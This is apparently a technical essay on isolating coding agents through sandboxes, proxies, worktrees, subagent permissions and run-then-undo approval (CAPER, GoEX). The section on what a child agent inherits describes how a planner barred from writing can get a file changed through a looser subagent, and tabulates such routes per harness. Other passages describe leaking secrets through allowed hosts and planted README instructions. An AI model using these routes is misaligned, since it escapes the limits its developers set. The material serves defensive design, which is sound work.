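If `migrate.py` runs in an environment with no route to the live database, nobody has to guess which database it will open. This is the main argument for sandboxing. In *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, Holloran (2026) argues that developers should limit what any command can touch instead of asking whether it should run. Someone who approves `npm install` also approves every script the new packages run during installation, usually without having read any of them. In a sandbox, those scripts are subject to the same limits as everything else.

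In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review appear to work well, but are features of those two products. Cheaper models, and models small enough to run on a laptop, make more mistakes and are more likely to follow planted instructions. Developers who use these models benefit most from a protection that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

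Most developers of coding agents seem to accept this argument. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source agents and finds that they isolate execution in similar ways but differ widely on matters such as condensing long conversations. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that four widely used products (Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026, though two of them leave it off by default.

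### What a sandbox has to limit

A sandbox can tightly limit access to files but not to the network. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) therefore splits the problem into layers, including files, network, data protection and resource limits.

A test run has to read the project, the installed packages and the language's own libraries. It doesn't need the login keys in the developer's home folder, and blocking access to them prevents the run from leaking them. Claude Code and Codex still let sandboxed commands read most of the machine by default, presumably because development tools keep settings and libraries in so many places that allowing only a short list of folders would break some tools. Blocking everything outside the project wouldn't protect the shop's `.env` file, which is inside the project, so the developer has to block that file by name or leave it out of the agent's copy.

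Writes are harder to restrict during planning because installers and most test runs need to write files. The usual compromise is to let commands write to the project folder and a temporary folder. But the project folder also holds the source code, so the simplest solution is to give the agent a copy of the project and let it write only there.

Many sandboxes control network access with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. The operating system blocks every direct connection, so a command can reach only the proxy, which checks the requested host against an allow-list. Cornelißen notes that this stops an upload to an address that isn't on the list, even when the upload command is buried in an installation script that nobody has read. An ordinary allow-list does not check what a command sends to a permitted host. Holloran warns that if the list includes `github.com`,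 an agent that has read a password can publish it there. A package registry, the server from which an installer downloads packages, gives an agent much less opportunity to leak data.

Programs also inherit environment variables from whatever started them. These named values often include passwords and access tokens, and a harness can remove these secrets before it runs a command. If an experiment needs a key, for example to download a private package, the proxy can supply it by credential replacement. The command gets at most a placeholder, and the proxy puts the real key into requests to hosts the user has named. A hijacked agent then can't steal the key, but it can still use it on those hosts while the sandbox is running.

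Limits on processor time and memory protect against more ordinary failures, such as a test that never finishes or a script that fills the machine's memory. Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which most of these products use on macOS and Linux, control what a program can access, but not how much memory or processor time it uses. The harness has to add a time limit, or the developer can use a container or a virtual machine with a fixed share of memory and processors.

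### Types of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host's operating system they share with the program inside, especially the kernel, which controls access to files, network and hardware. An operating-system sandbox runs an ordinary process on the host's kernel, which blocks certain requests. A container, such as a Docker container, also uses the host's kernel but gives the process its own file system and view of the network. A virtual machine has a separate kernel on virtual hardware, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. WebAssembly emulation uses a program that imitates a whole processor and runs a small operating system on it. The program is in WebAssembly, a portable format that web browsers can also run.

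| Type | What separates guest from host | Start-up cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel enforces on a process | Almost none | Uses the developer's own tools, but breaks those that write outside the permitted folders |
| Container | A separate file system and network view on a shared kernel | Low once someone has built the image | Runs most Linux software, which someone has to install in the image |
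| Virtual machine | A separate kernel on virtual hardware | Low for a microVM, higher for a full desktop system | Runs nearly anything made for the guest system, but someone has to connect files and services |
| WebAssembly emulation | A separate kernel on a processor imitated in software | A full boot, then slow execution | Needs little on the host, but runs only software for the imitated processor |

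All four products that Cornelißen compared use operating-system sandboxes. Holloran considers these, or a locked-down container, reasonable while a developer is watching. For agents that run unattended, he recommends a microVM, and he reports that Anthropic does too in its guidance. This is because operating-system sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, which leaves one layer fewer between the program and the host than a microVM does.

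For a planning experiment, compatibility with the developer's setup may matter more than the strength of the isolation. An operating-system sandbox runs tests with the tools the developer uses. Passing tests in a virtual machine with different packages is weaker evidence that they would pass on the developer's setup.

### The Codex sandbox

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands on the user's own machine within file and network limits that the user controls. OpenAI's first defence is the model's training, and Bolin presents the sandbox as a further layer of defence in the harness.

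Codex's sandbox is on from the start. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, commands can by default read files almost anywhere, but they can write only inside the workspace and can't use the internet. The workspace covers the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`, but OpenAI keeps the `.git` folder inside it read-only, along with two folders of agent settings. If the destructive `make clean` from Wu and colleagues' example ran in this sandbox, the project's history would survive, and the developer could restore every committed file from it.

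OpenAI's work on Windows shows the difference between a limit that programs can ignore and one that the operating system enforces. macOS and Linux have suitable sandboxing tools, but Windows had none. Wiesen rejected Microsoft's throwaway virtual machine because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include it. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start almost any program.

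Wiesen's first prototype controlled file writes well. It created an extra identity for the sandbox, and Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission. To restrict network access, the prototype could do little more than set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address and substitute dummy versions for some network tools. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but a program could still get through by ignoring the settings and opening its own connection. Wiesen judged this too risky. In the redesigned sandbox, offline commands run under a separate Windows account whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the first design had tried to avoid. According to Cornelißen, Copilot's sandbox still had the weaker kind of network protection on Windows in October 2026.

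Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the proxy, a separate setting. The proxy's allow-list starts empty, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. By default, the proxy also blocks local and private addresses, even when an allowed host name resolves to one. This would block the shop's test database until the developer added its exact address, but it would also block a live database on the company's internal network.

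Codex's cloud version installs dependencies in a separate setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the installation needs. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

Neither of Codex's usual local modes quite fits a planning experiment. Read-only mode requires approval for commands, and the default workspace mode lets the agent edit the source code. Starting Codex in a copy of the project avoids both problems. Users can also write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI often prefers such a rule to widening the sandbox for everything. A rule for `make test` would be a mistake, because whatever the Makefile runs would also run outside the sandbox.

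### Claude Code's shell sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and a user can turn it on with `/sandbox` or in a settings file. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory and a temporary folder. It can read most of the machine, including files that hold login keys, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment. It can reach the network only through a proxy, whose list of allowed hosts starts empty. The permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to connect to a host that is not on the list.

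With these defaults, `make test` could read the shop's `.env` file but could not connect directly to the database that the password opens. Holloran recommends tighter settings, which block reads in the home folder outside the project, allow only one package registry, and remove two access tokens before each command. Even with these settings, `.env` would be readable because it is part of the project.

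Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do hooks and local MCP servers. A sandbox rule that blocks `.env` stops a test script from reading the file, but the agent can still open it with the file reader unless a permission rule forbids that too. The sandbox's list of hosts doesn't apply to the web fetching tool either, so if a developer configures only the sandbox, the agent can still leak a password by including it in the address of a page it fetches. Copilot's sandbox includes local MCP servers by default, according to Cornelißen.

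When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. A user who has approved prompts all afternoon may well approve this one too, and the command then runs with full access. Holloran points to a setting that turns these retries off. This makes sense for planning, because a failed experiment does less harm than an unrestricted one. Similarly, GitHub (2026) states that if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the Copilot app's sandboxed shell stops with an error rather than running without them.

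Commands in Claude Code's sandbox still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses auto-allow, which can run them without asking. Auto-allow does not approve any additional commands in plan mode, probably because the sandbox by default lets commands write to the working directory, where the source code is. A sandboxed command could therefore make a change that the user has not approved. A developer who wants a planning agent to experiment without interruptions still needs narrow allow rules or the classifier.

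### Where to put the agent

Willison, writing for the software company Prime Radiant, released three prototypes in November 2026 that work with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. In each of them the agent runs on the developer's computer as usual, but its commands run somewhere else:

1. The developer starts a sandbox and names the folders it may use, each either read-only or writable.
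2. The developer starts the agent with the sandbox's address. In the Pi example, a further option turns off the agent's built-in tools.
3. The agent sends each command to the sandbox, which runs it in a small Linux system and returns the output.

The shared folders and an optional proxy are the only ways out of the Linux system. Commands have no network access without the proxy, and with it they can reach only the hosts the developer allows. The proxy adds API keys to requests for particular hosts, so neither the sandbox nor the agent ever holds the keys. A web page shows a log of network requests and lets the developer change the rules.

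The three prototypes isolate Linux in different ways. One uses Apple's container software, and another uses QEMU, which runs virtual machines, through Microsoft's Quicksand project. The third runs Linux on v86, a WebAssembly emulator, and needs only the JavaScript runtime Node.js. It is the easiest to try, but its Linux system identifies the processor as 32-bit. If version 2 of the shop's database library comes only in 64-bit builds, the agent can't test it there. All three prototypes accept commands in the same form, so the developer can switch between them without changing the agent.

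Willison considered running the agent inside the sandbox, as the cloud service Sprites does, and decided against it. An agent that shares a sandbox with its own harness can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, which leads to odd behaviour. Keeping the agent outside also makes the boundary clearer and easier to audit.

Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent inside the sandbox. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) ran a coding agent called Command Code in one of its microVMs, while a proxy on the host supplied the agent's API key. The main advantage of this design is that the sandbox also contains the agent's file reader, web tools and local MCP servers, which closes the gap in Claude Code's sandbox. The disadvantage is that the sandbox needs a permanent connection to the company that runs the model, and the agent's login is inside the sandbox with the untrusted code unless a proxy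 keeps it outside. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal Codex's credentials when Codex runs without its sandbox inside a development container.

For planning, it works better to run the agent outside the sandbox and send its commands in, provided that the agent has no tool that acts on the host. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that planning and execution need very different permissions. The agent has to read the project to understand it, while the tests need to write files but don't need the developer's keys. Keeping the agent outside lets planning and execution have separate limits. If the developer would rather not check every tool, running the agent inside a microVM is safer.

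### Missing services and other objections

O’Shei's most serious practical objection is also that real projects depend on databases and internal network services. Tests fail when they can't reach these services, and developers are tempted to open the network a little further each time until no isolation is left. File limits cause similar trouble. kai_kou, in *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった*, describes infrastructure tools such as `kubectl` and `terraform` that can stop working in Claude Code's sandbox because they write outside the working directory. Claude Code later let users permit writes everywhere and restrict only the network, which keeps a script from sending data out but no longer protects against one that deletes files.

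OpenAI restricts Codex's network access in its own work. Its managed policy allows expected hosts, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But OpenAI also lets Codex connect to services on the local machine, which the default proxy settings forbid. This is reasonable if those services are test copies, but it would expose a live database if the developer's laptop had an open connection to it.

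When tests need a service that the sandbox can't reach, the best solution is to run a copy of it inside the sandbox, such as a database with copied data. If that is impractical, the developer can allow one exact address, which is far safer than opening the network. Some services, such as a payment provider, are hard to copy, and the plan then has to list the affected tests as not run. It also helps to run the suite with version 1 in the same sandbox first, since a test that fails with both versions probably fails because of the sandbox or an old bug rather than version 2.

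The objection is still largely valid for a company with dozens of connected services, where building the test environment may take more work than the experiment is worth. For a project with one database, the setup is modest and the developer only has to do it once.

A sandboxed script can still delete source code in a folder it may write to, and the agent can alter the Makefile so that it does damage later, when the developer runs it outside the sandbox. Protecting `.git` helps only with committed work. Working in a disposable copy protects against both problems, because the developer discards the altered files with the copy. The copy can be an ordinary folder or a Git worktree, but it has to be separate from the files the developer keeps using.

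Any boundary can fail because of a flaw in the software that enforces it or a mistake in its settings, which is a good reason to keep live passwords and real customer data away from the experiment even when the sandbox seems sound.

### A permission scope for the database migration

The shop's two questions need surprisingly little access. Before the agent starts, the developer copies the 40,000 orders into two test databases, because the tests may alter the rows that the migration has to count. The developer makes these copies outside the sandbox, since they require the live password, and replaces customers' names and addresses with invented ones. The agent also gets a copy of the project without `.env` and with a settings file that points to a test database. Following the example of Codex's cloud version, the experiment then runs in two phases:

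| Limit | Installing version 2 | Running the tests and the migration |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | The project copy and system libraries | The same |
| File writes | The project copy | The project copy |
| Network | One package registry | The two test databases only |
| Secrets | None | A password that works only on the test databases |
| Time and memory | 10 minutes, 4 GB | 30 minutes, 4 GB |

A hostile package could run code during installation, but there would be no orders to steal. In the second phase it could read the orders but couldn't send them to an outside host. Data could still leak through whatever the tests print, which goes back to the agent and from there to the company that runs the model. Replacing the customers' details in advance removes most of that risk, and `migrate.py` only needs to report row counts.

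Within these limits the agent can run `make test` and `migrate.py` repeatedly without anyone judging the commands. It finds the 312 unreadable dates, and two tests that fail with both versions because they call the payment provider. The developer sees both results in the plan. If `make test` begins by wiping its database, the developer loses only a copy and learns of the fault before anyone runs the tests against live data.

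## Handing the experiment to a separate subagent

A sandbox limits what an experiment can reach, but some agent still has to run it. If the planner does, it needs a shell, and everything the tests print ends up in its context alongside the developer's request. Alternatively, the planner can keep narrow permissions and ask a subagent to run throwaway code elsewhere. In the shop example, the subagent would install version 2, run the tests, try `migrate.py` on copied orders and send back a page of results. The planner would then write the plan from that page.

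### Least privilege and the confused deputy

One argument for this design is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. An agent that both plans and experiments holds the permissions for both jobs throughout the session. With two agents, the planner can read the project but not run it, and the experiment subagent can run code only on copies.

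*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a related problem. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

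A coding agent can easily end up in the compiler's position, because it holds the developer's permissions and also reads text written by strangers. Splitting the work helps, since the agent that reads the README can no longer run commands. But the experiment subagent is now a deputy too, because it takes requests from the planner and can do things the planner can't. If a planted line in the README leads the planner to request a migration of the live database, the subagent may well try it.

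Hardy's solution was to make each request carry its own permission, so that nobody can name a file to a program without also having the right to use it. The shop can get much of the same protection by giving the subagent a password that works only on the test databases. The subagent then cannot change a live order, whatever the planner asks for.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) applied isolation of this kind to assistants that use several apps. Each app runs in its own process with its own model and memory, and a trusted hub passes messages between them. In one case study, a malicious ride-hailing app tries to change a competitor's fare quote. The attack works when both apps share a context and fails when they are isolated. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three quarters of the queries tested. Coding subagents usually have separate contexts as well, but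 they often share a computer, a user account and files, which also need to be separated for an experiment.

### Subagent settings in Claude Code

A developer defines a Claude Code subagent in a text file, with settings at the top and instructions below. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the settings as of November 2026. The `tools` setting lists what the subagent may use. With only `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob` and `Bash`, it can search files and run commands. It has no editing tool, but it can still write files through the shell. Leaving out `Agent` stops it from starting its own subagents, which Claude Code otherwise allows to a depth of three.

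A subagent's `permissionMode` setting matters mainly when the main conversation is in manual mode. A developer can then use it to give the subagent looser rules than the main conversation has. If the main conversation is in plan or auto mode, an ordinary subagent runs in the same mode, whatever its file specifies.

`maxTurns` limits the number of turns a subagent can take, so it can't keep trying things indefinitely. When a subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code returns its unfinished work marked as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent later. The limit doesn't measure time, so it won't stop a single command that hangs.

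In plan mode, Claude Code uses a built-in subagent called Plan for research, which keeps search results out of the main conversation. Plan has only read-only tools, so a developer who wants to run experiments has to define a custom subagent. In plan mode, that subagent's commands get the same review as the planner's, and its edits remain blocked. Anthropic documents no exception for edits inside the subagent's own worktree. The subagent could run the shop's tests once the classifier or the user approved them, but if it needed a small script, it would have to create the script through the shell.

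Mistakes in the file tend to remove limits without a visible warning. Claude Code ignores settings it doesn't recognise, so a subagent with `isolated: worktree` instead of `isolation: worktree` would run in the real project. A developer can also attach hooks to a subagent, for example to refuse certain commands, but the subagent runs without the hooks in its file if the developer hasn't marked the project folder as trusted. On macOS and Linux, a hook script without execute permission blocks nothing.

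Agent teams, an optional feature in which several agents work alongside each other, create another exception. When teams are enabled in an interactive session, a subagent that Claude names usually starts as a teammate. Teammates follow separate rules and are exempt from the one that keeps subagents in plan mode. They also ignore the worktree setting in the subagent's file and work in the main session's folder. Claude may name a subagent without asking, so a developer who relies on the worktree should leave teams off. The developer can also ask the subagent to print its working directory before it runs anything else.

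### What a worktree separates

With `isolation: worktree`, Claude Code gives the subagent a fresh copy of the project's tracked files on a new branch. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, it then blocks four kinds of request:

1. An edit to a file in the main checkout, which is the developer's own working folder.
2. A command whose working directory is the main checkout, or whose working directory Claude Code can't verify.
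3. A command that redirects Git into the main checkout, for example with `git -C`.
4. A command whose text leaves it unclear whether any Git commands it runs will stay in the worktree.

Commands in PowerShell, a shell common on Windows, get only the working-directory check. All four checks apply to a request before it runs. As Anthropic describes them, none would stop a Python script in the worktree from opening a file in the main checkout by its full path.

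A worktree doesn't limit network access either. It is an ordinary folder, and programs in it run under the developer's account with the same connections and environment variables. This means `migrate.py` can reach the live database if the developer's laptop can.

Secrets are a little better protected, because Git doesn't usually track `.env` and so a new worktree doesn't contain it. But the shop's software may not start without that file, and developers can list such files in `.worktreeinclude` to have Claude Code copy them into every new worktree. Anthropic's own example copies `.env` and a file of secrets. By default, Claude Code also puts worktrees in `.claude/worktrees/` inside the project, a few levels below the original `.env`. Some libraries that load settings, such as python-dotenv, search the parent folders until they find such a file, so a test suite could pick up the live password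 even if nobody copied it.

A worktree also shares the main checkout's `.git` folder by design, so if the subagent deletes another branch, the developer loses it too. Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to this shared folder so that `git commit` works. noumen, a small library for building agents, leaves worktrees off by default partly for this reason. Its *Worktrees & Plan Mode* warns of side effects on files and Git "beyond the normal sandbox scope".

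Approvals given for the experiment can also apply outside it. If the user approves a command in a worktree with "don't ask again", Claude Code usually saves the rule in the main checkout, where it applies to every worktree and remains after the experiment's worktree is gone. When a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the main conversation gets that permission too. A developer can keep the planner's permissions narrow by approving the subagent's commands one at a time.

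The worktree may not contain the right code. By default, Claude Code starts it from the main branch of the shared repository, not from the developer's current branch. If the shop's colleague hasn't merged `migrate.py` yet, the subagent won't find it. Setting `worktree.baseRef` to `head` makes the worktree start from the developer's latest commit, but uncommitted changes will still be missing.

### What a child agent inherits

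A planner that is barred from writing files can get around the restriction if it can start a subagent that has no such ban. After the harness refuses its edit, the planner can ask a general-purpose subagent to make the same edit, and the harness checks that request against the subagent's permissions instead of the planner's. A planner might do this just to finish its task, even if no hostile text told it to.

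Whether handing the experiment to a subagent works depends on which restrictions the subagent inherits. AgentScope plans to pass its plan-mode restriction down to subagents in a future release. Until then, a developer can give the subagent only reading tools or put it into plan mode separately.

In OpenCode, a custom subagent uses its own permissions, which OpenCode says are not a subset of its parent's. According to Learn OpenCode, a third-party tutorial, the subagent also inherits the parent session's deny rules and its rules on folders outside the project. A subagent may therefore be able to run a command without asking, even if its parent would have needed approval. In Deep Agents, LangChain's harness, any file-access rules written for a subagent similarly replace the parent's.

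According to OpenAI, Codex subagents inherit the session's sandbox policy. Codex also reapplies any sandbox or approval choices the user made during the session, even if the subagent's own file sets something else. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that the policy also applies to subagents that Codex starts on its own initiative, which is a newer option. Codex's plan mode doesn't turn on the read-only sandbox, so a subagent started during planning may inherit a sandbox that lets it edit the project.

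| Harness | What the child gets | How a planner that may not write could still get a file changed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | Its own tools, without the plan-mode restriction | By starting a child that has a writing tool |
| Deep Agents | Its own file rules, if it has any | By starting a child with looser rules |
| OpenCode | Its own permissions and the parent's deny rules | By using a child for a change that the parent would have to ask about |
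| Codex | The session's sandbox policy | By starting a child while the sandbox allows writing |
| Claude Code | Plan mode | Possibly by starting a teammate, or directly in a terminal session with bypass available |

One way to stop a planner from making changes through a subagent is to make all its subagents read-only. A code change titled *fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path* does this by replacing the general-purpose subagent with a read-only one during planning. It also refuses commands that would otherwise prompt the user, so nobody can approve a command with side effects. These restrictions enforce the ban on changes much more firmly, but they also rule out the experiment.

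An experiment subagent needs permissions that its parent lacks, so strict inheritance doesn't suit it. Giving each child whatever permissions its own file grants is dangerous if the planner can edit that file or choose among many children. A better rule is for the developer to fix the subagent's permissions in advance, so that the planner decides only whether to use it and what to ask. OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through messaging apps, has this kind of limit in its *Tool policy*. It always removes certain tools from subagents, including those for sending messages and scheduling jobs, and ordinary allow rules can't restore them.

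Claude Code and Codex each support part of this. Claude Code can give a subagent its own folder, but in plan mode the subagent gets no wider permissions than the planner has. In Codex, the file that defines a subagent can set that subagent's sandbox mode, so a developer could configure a read-only planner and a subagent that can write, as long as the user doesn't choose read-only during the session. But OpenAI lists no worktree setting for subagents, so the subagent would write to the planner's folder.

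The planner must also be unable to change the subagent's definition, because Claude Code picks up an edited definition within seconds and uses it for the next subagent. Plan mode normally blocks such an edit. Even outside plan mode, an allow rule in the settings can't approve a write to `.claude`, where the project's definitions are. Claude Code also doesn't accept one agent's message as the user's approval, so the planner can't widen the subagent's permissions by telling it that the user has agreed.

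### A specification for the database migration

Neither Claude Code nor Codex has a built-in subagent for running experiments during planning. OpenAI's documentation includes a fairly close example, `browser_debugger`, which reproduces a bug and reports what happened, while a different agent makes the fix. However, its sandbox lets it write to the workspace, and the only rule against editing the application is in its instructions.

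The specification below for the shop is a construction from features that Anthropic documents. It is not a product or a tested configuration. The subagent's file would begin like this:

```yaml
---
name: migration-experiment
description: Tests version 2 of the database library on copied data
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Bash
isolation: worktree
maxTurns: 40
hooks:
  PreToolUse:
    - matcher: "Bash"
      hooks:
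        - type: command
          command: "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/scripts/check-command.sh"
---
```

The hook runs a script that the developer has written, which refuses any command without a time limit. The variable in its path should point to the main checkout rather than the worktree, so that the subagent can't switch the check off by editing its own copy. The rest of the specification is as follows:

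| Part | Content | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which tests pass with version 1 and with version 2? Does `migrate.py` keep all 40,000 orders? | Only the planner's message and the subagent's instructions |
| Copied inputs | The developer's latest commit, a settings file for the test databases, and two databases of copied orders with invented customer details | The worktree settings, `.worktreeinclude`, and a script that fills the databases when the subagent starts |
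| Permission scope | Writes to the worktree; the package registry during installation; only the test databases afterwards; no live password | The tool list, the sandbox, and rules that block the original `.env` |
| Budget | 40 turns, 10 minutes for the installation, 30 minutes for each test run or migration | `maxTurns` and the hook |
| Stop conditions | Version 2 does not install, a settings file names a database other than the test copies, or a step needs access outside the scope | Instructions, with the sandbox as a backstop |
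| Report | Commit, library versions, commands and exit codes, results for each test, row counts before and after, and anything not run | Only the instructions |
| Disposal | Delete the test databases, then the worktree and its branch | A script when the subagent stops, then the developer |

The subagent stops when it needs more access, so that the developer can decide whether the answer is worth a wider scope.

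Claude Code has no sandbox setting for individual subagents, so the subagent's sandbox also covers the planner's commands. This is acceptable here because the planner has no reason to contact the network from a shell. Temporary access to the package registry is easier to arrange. When the classifier reviews commands in auto mode, the agent can list the hosts a sandboxed command needs, and approval gives only that command access to them. If a developer's plan mode doesn't offer this, the developer can install version 2 in a copy of the environment before planning starts.

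The script that fills the test databases should restore them from a saved file of copied orders. If it copied the live orders each time, the planner could trigger access to the live database just by starting a subagent.

Claude Code automatically removes a subagent's worktree only if the subagent changed nothing, and its later clean-up skips any worktree with changed or untracked files. An experiment nearly always leaves such files, so the developer has to remove the worktree with `git worktree remove --force`. If the developer waits until after deciding on the plan, the full test logs are still there to check against the report. The orders should stay in the test databases so that a forgotten worktree doesn't contain customer data.

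### The spike procedure in Hermes

Programmers call a short, throwaway experiment a spike. Hermes, a coding agent from Nous Research, comes with written instructions for running a spike before a project starts. Barbaste and colleagues describe it as the fastest-growing harness on GitHub, so many developers may already have these instructions installed.

Nous Research's *Spike* has the agent break an idea into two to five questions that an experiment can answer. Each question has a starting condition, an action and an expected result. For the migration, one might be "Given a copy of 40,000 orders, when `migrate.py` finishes, then the new table has 40,000 rows." The agent shows the user its list and starts with the question most likely to show that the idea won't work. For each question, it does a little research, builds something small that runs, and gives a verdict of validated, partial or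 invalidated.

The procedure has good advice on avoiding false confidence. The agent must not declare success after one run that went well, and it should follow up surprising results. Nous Research counts an invalidated idea as a successful spike, which should make the agent less inclined to force a positive result. The shop's specification would be better with these rules. It would also benefit from the ordering rule, since counting migrated rows is pointless if version 2 doesn't install.

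Hermes's approach is much weaker as a way of running experiments safely. The agent works in a `spikes/` folder in the real project and has a terminal. Nous Research advises against using Docker unless the question requires it, because setting it up slows down a quick experiment. There is no worktree, no limit on network access and no time budget. When two approaches need comparing, Hermes can give each to a subagent, but in the example both subagents get terminal, file and web tools. The code is supposed to be disposable, but the instructions don't include a step to delete it.

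That tradeoff is reasonable for trying out a library on made-up data, but it would be reckless for `migrate.py`, which opens whatever database the settings file specifies.

### Cost, lost context and supervision

Running a command through a subagent uses more resources than running it directly. OpenAI says that Codex's subagent workflows use more tokens (the units of text that companies bill for) than comparable runs with one agent. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count towards the user's limits, and an ordinary subagent may spend time rereading files that the planner has already read. A subagent is therefore a poor choice for running a test suite that takes ten seconds.

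The planner may also not get results when it needs them. By default, subagents in interactive Claude Code sessions run in the background and return their results in a later turn. The planner can't pause for them, so it could finish its plan before the row counts come back unless the developer changes the setting that prevents waiting. As of June 2026, Codex by default started a subagent only when the user explicitly asked for one, so a planner that discovers while planning that it needs an experiment has to ask the user or use the newer proactive mode.

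More seriously, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code sees only the task message that the planner writes, not the conversation. If the developer said an hour ago that two payment tests always fail, the subagent may waste half its turns investigating them. A restriction given in conversation, such as "don't use the staging server", can be lost in the same way. Custom subagents normally receive the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, so lasting instructions belong there.

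Claude Code also offers a fork, a subagent that, unlike a fresh one, inherits the whole conversation. A fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs that context. But it also gets the planner's tools and has read everything the planner has read, including any planted instructions, so it loses most of the benefit of using a second agent. For a safety experiment, a fresh subagent with a carefully written task is better, and the planner can resume it later with follow-up questions.

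Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context, and using subagents for tasks, such as running a test suite, that produce long output or need tighter tool restrictions. Migration experiments fit both descriptions, so its advice doesn't settle where to run them.

A second agent also needs supervision. It can misread its task, ask for permissions and return a misleading report, and the developer has two sets of actions to follow. Claude Code and Codex both show which agent is asking for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier in auto mode reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action that needs review while it runs, and the work and report when it finishes. If the classifier flags the report, the planner still receives it, with a warning at the top.

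*Building an internal agent* describes adding subagents to a company's own system. The writer, a practitioner, doubts that they improve security much. He or she grants that separating access to outside material from access to internal resources could "introduce friction", but doesn't think running an operation in a subagent with less access is meaningfully better. The writer found little use for subagents at first, but they later became very useful for narrow decisions inside ordinary programs.

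This criticism applies to a second agent with the same access as the first. Asking a subagent to run `migrate.py` with the live password is no safer than running it directly. The protection comes from copying the data, restricting the network and withholding the password, and a developer can do all of these for a single command without another model. IsolateGPT shows that separation can block some attacks between components, but that protection depends on enforced isolation and a trusted hub, not just on having several models.

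For the shop's test suite, the planner could send `make test` to the sandbox and read the result. A subagent makes more sense for the migration, because it would have to find out why the script cannot interpret 312 dates, try a repair on the copy, run the migration again and check whether other rows change. That could take thirty commands and produce thousands of lines of output, most of which the planner doesn't need.

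## Running a command first and undoing it if it does harm

An approver who judges `make test` before it runs has to guess what it will do. If the harness can undo a command, the approver can let it run first and then judge what it did.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed this approach for language-model agents in general. They argued that code is hard to check by reading and that people can often judge its results more easily. They conceded that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

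Letting an agent act first is reasonable only if someone can undo the action, and GoEX offers two ways to undo it. With reversal, the model writes a second operation meant to cancel the first, and GoEX can test the pair on a small made-up database. With versioning, GoEX keeps the old state, for example by holding a database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Reversal lets other people keep using the database in the meantime, but the model may get the second operation wrong. Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, which matters more than shared access when an experiment runs on a copy that nobody else is using.

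### How CAPER handles one command

Wu and colleagues built CAPER for commands like their `make clean && make`, which deletes only build output in one project but source code and history in another. CAPER handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there while a tracing tool records the files, processes and connections involved. It holds the output back from the agent.
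3. It condenses the record into an effects report.
4. An approver, which is a language model separate from the agent, compares the effects with the user's request.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

An allowed command runs only once, because the trial run is also the real one. In the first project, the effects report would list deleted build files, and the approver could keep the changes. In the second, it would list the deleted source code and `.git` folder, and CAPER would restore both.

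Most of a raw trace is routine, so the report has to be short. On SABER, one of the two benchmarks in the tests, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, output, and reads of protected files such as `.env`. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also shows which files a process had read before it printed something or tried to connect, since that sequence may point to a leak. If the output seems to contain a password, the report gives only the type of secret.

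In one recorded case, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a dependency check that came with the project. The report showed that the script had read `.env` and then tried to contact outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. There was no sign in the request or the command that the script would do this.

CAPER's approver also sees the conversation, including shortened tool outputs, whereas Claude Code's classifier never receives tool outputs. Both these outputs and the changed lines in the report can contain planted instructions. Wu and colleagues tell the approver to treat all of this text as evidence and not to follow instructions in it, but the approver is a model and could follow them anyway.

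### Tests on SABER and on hidden harm

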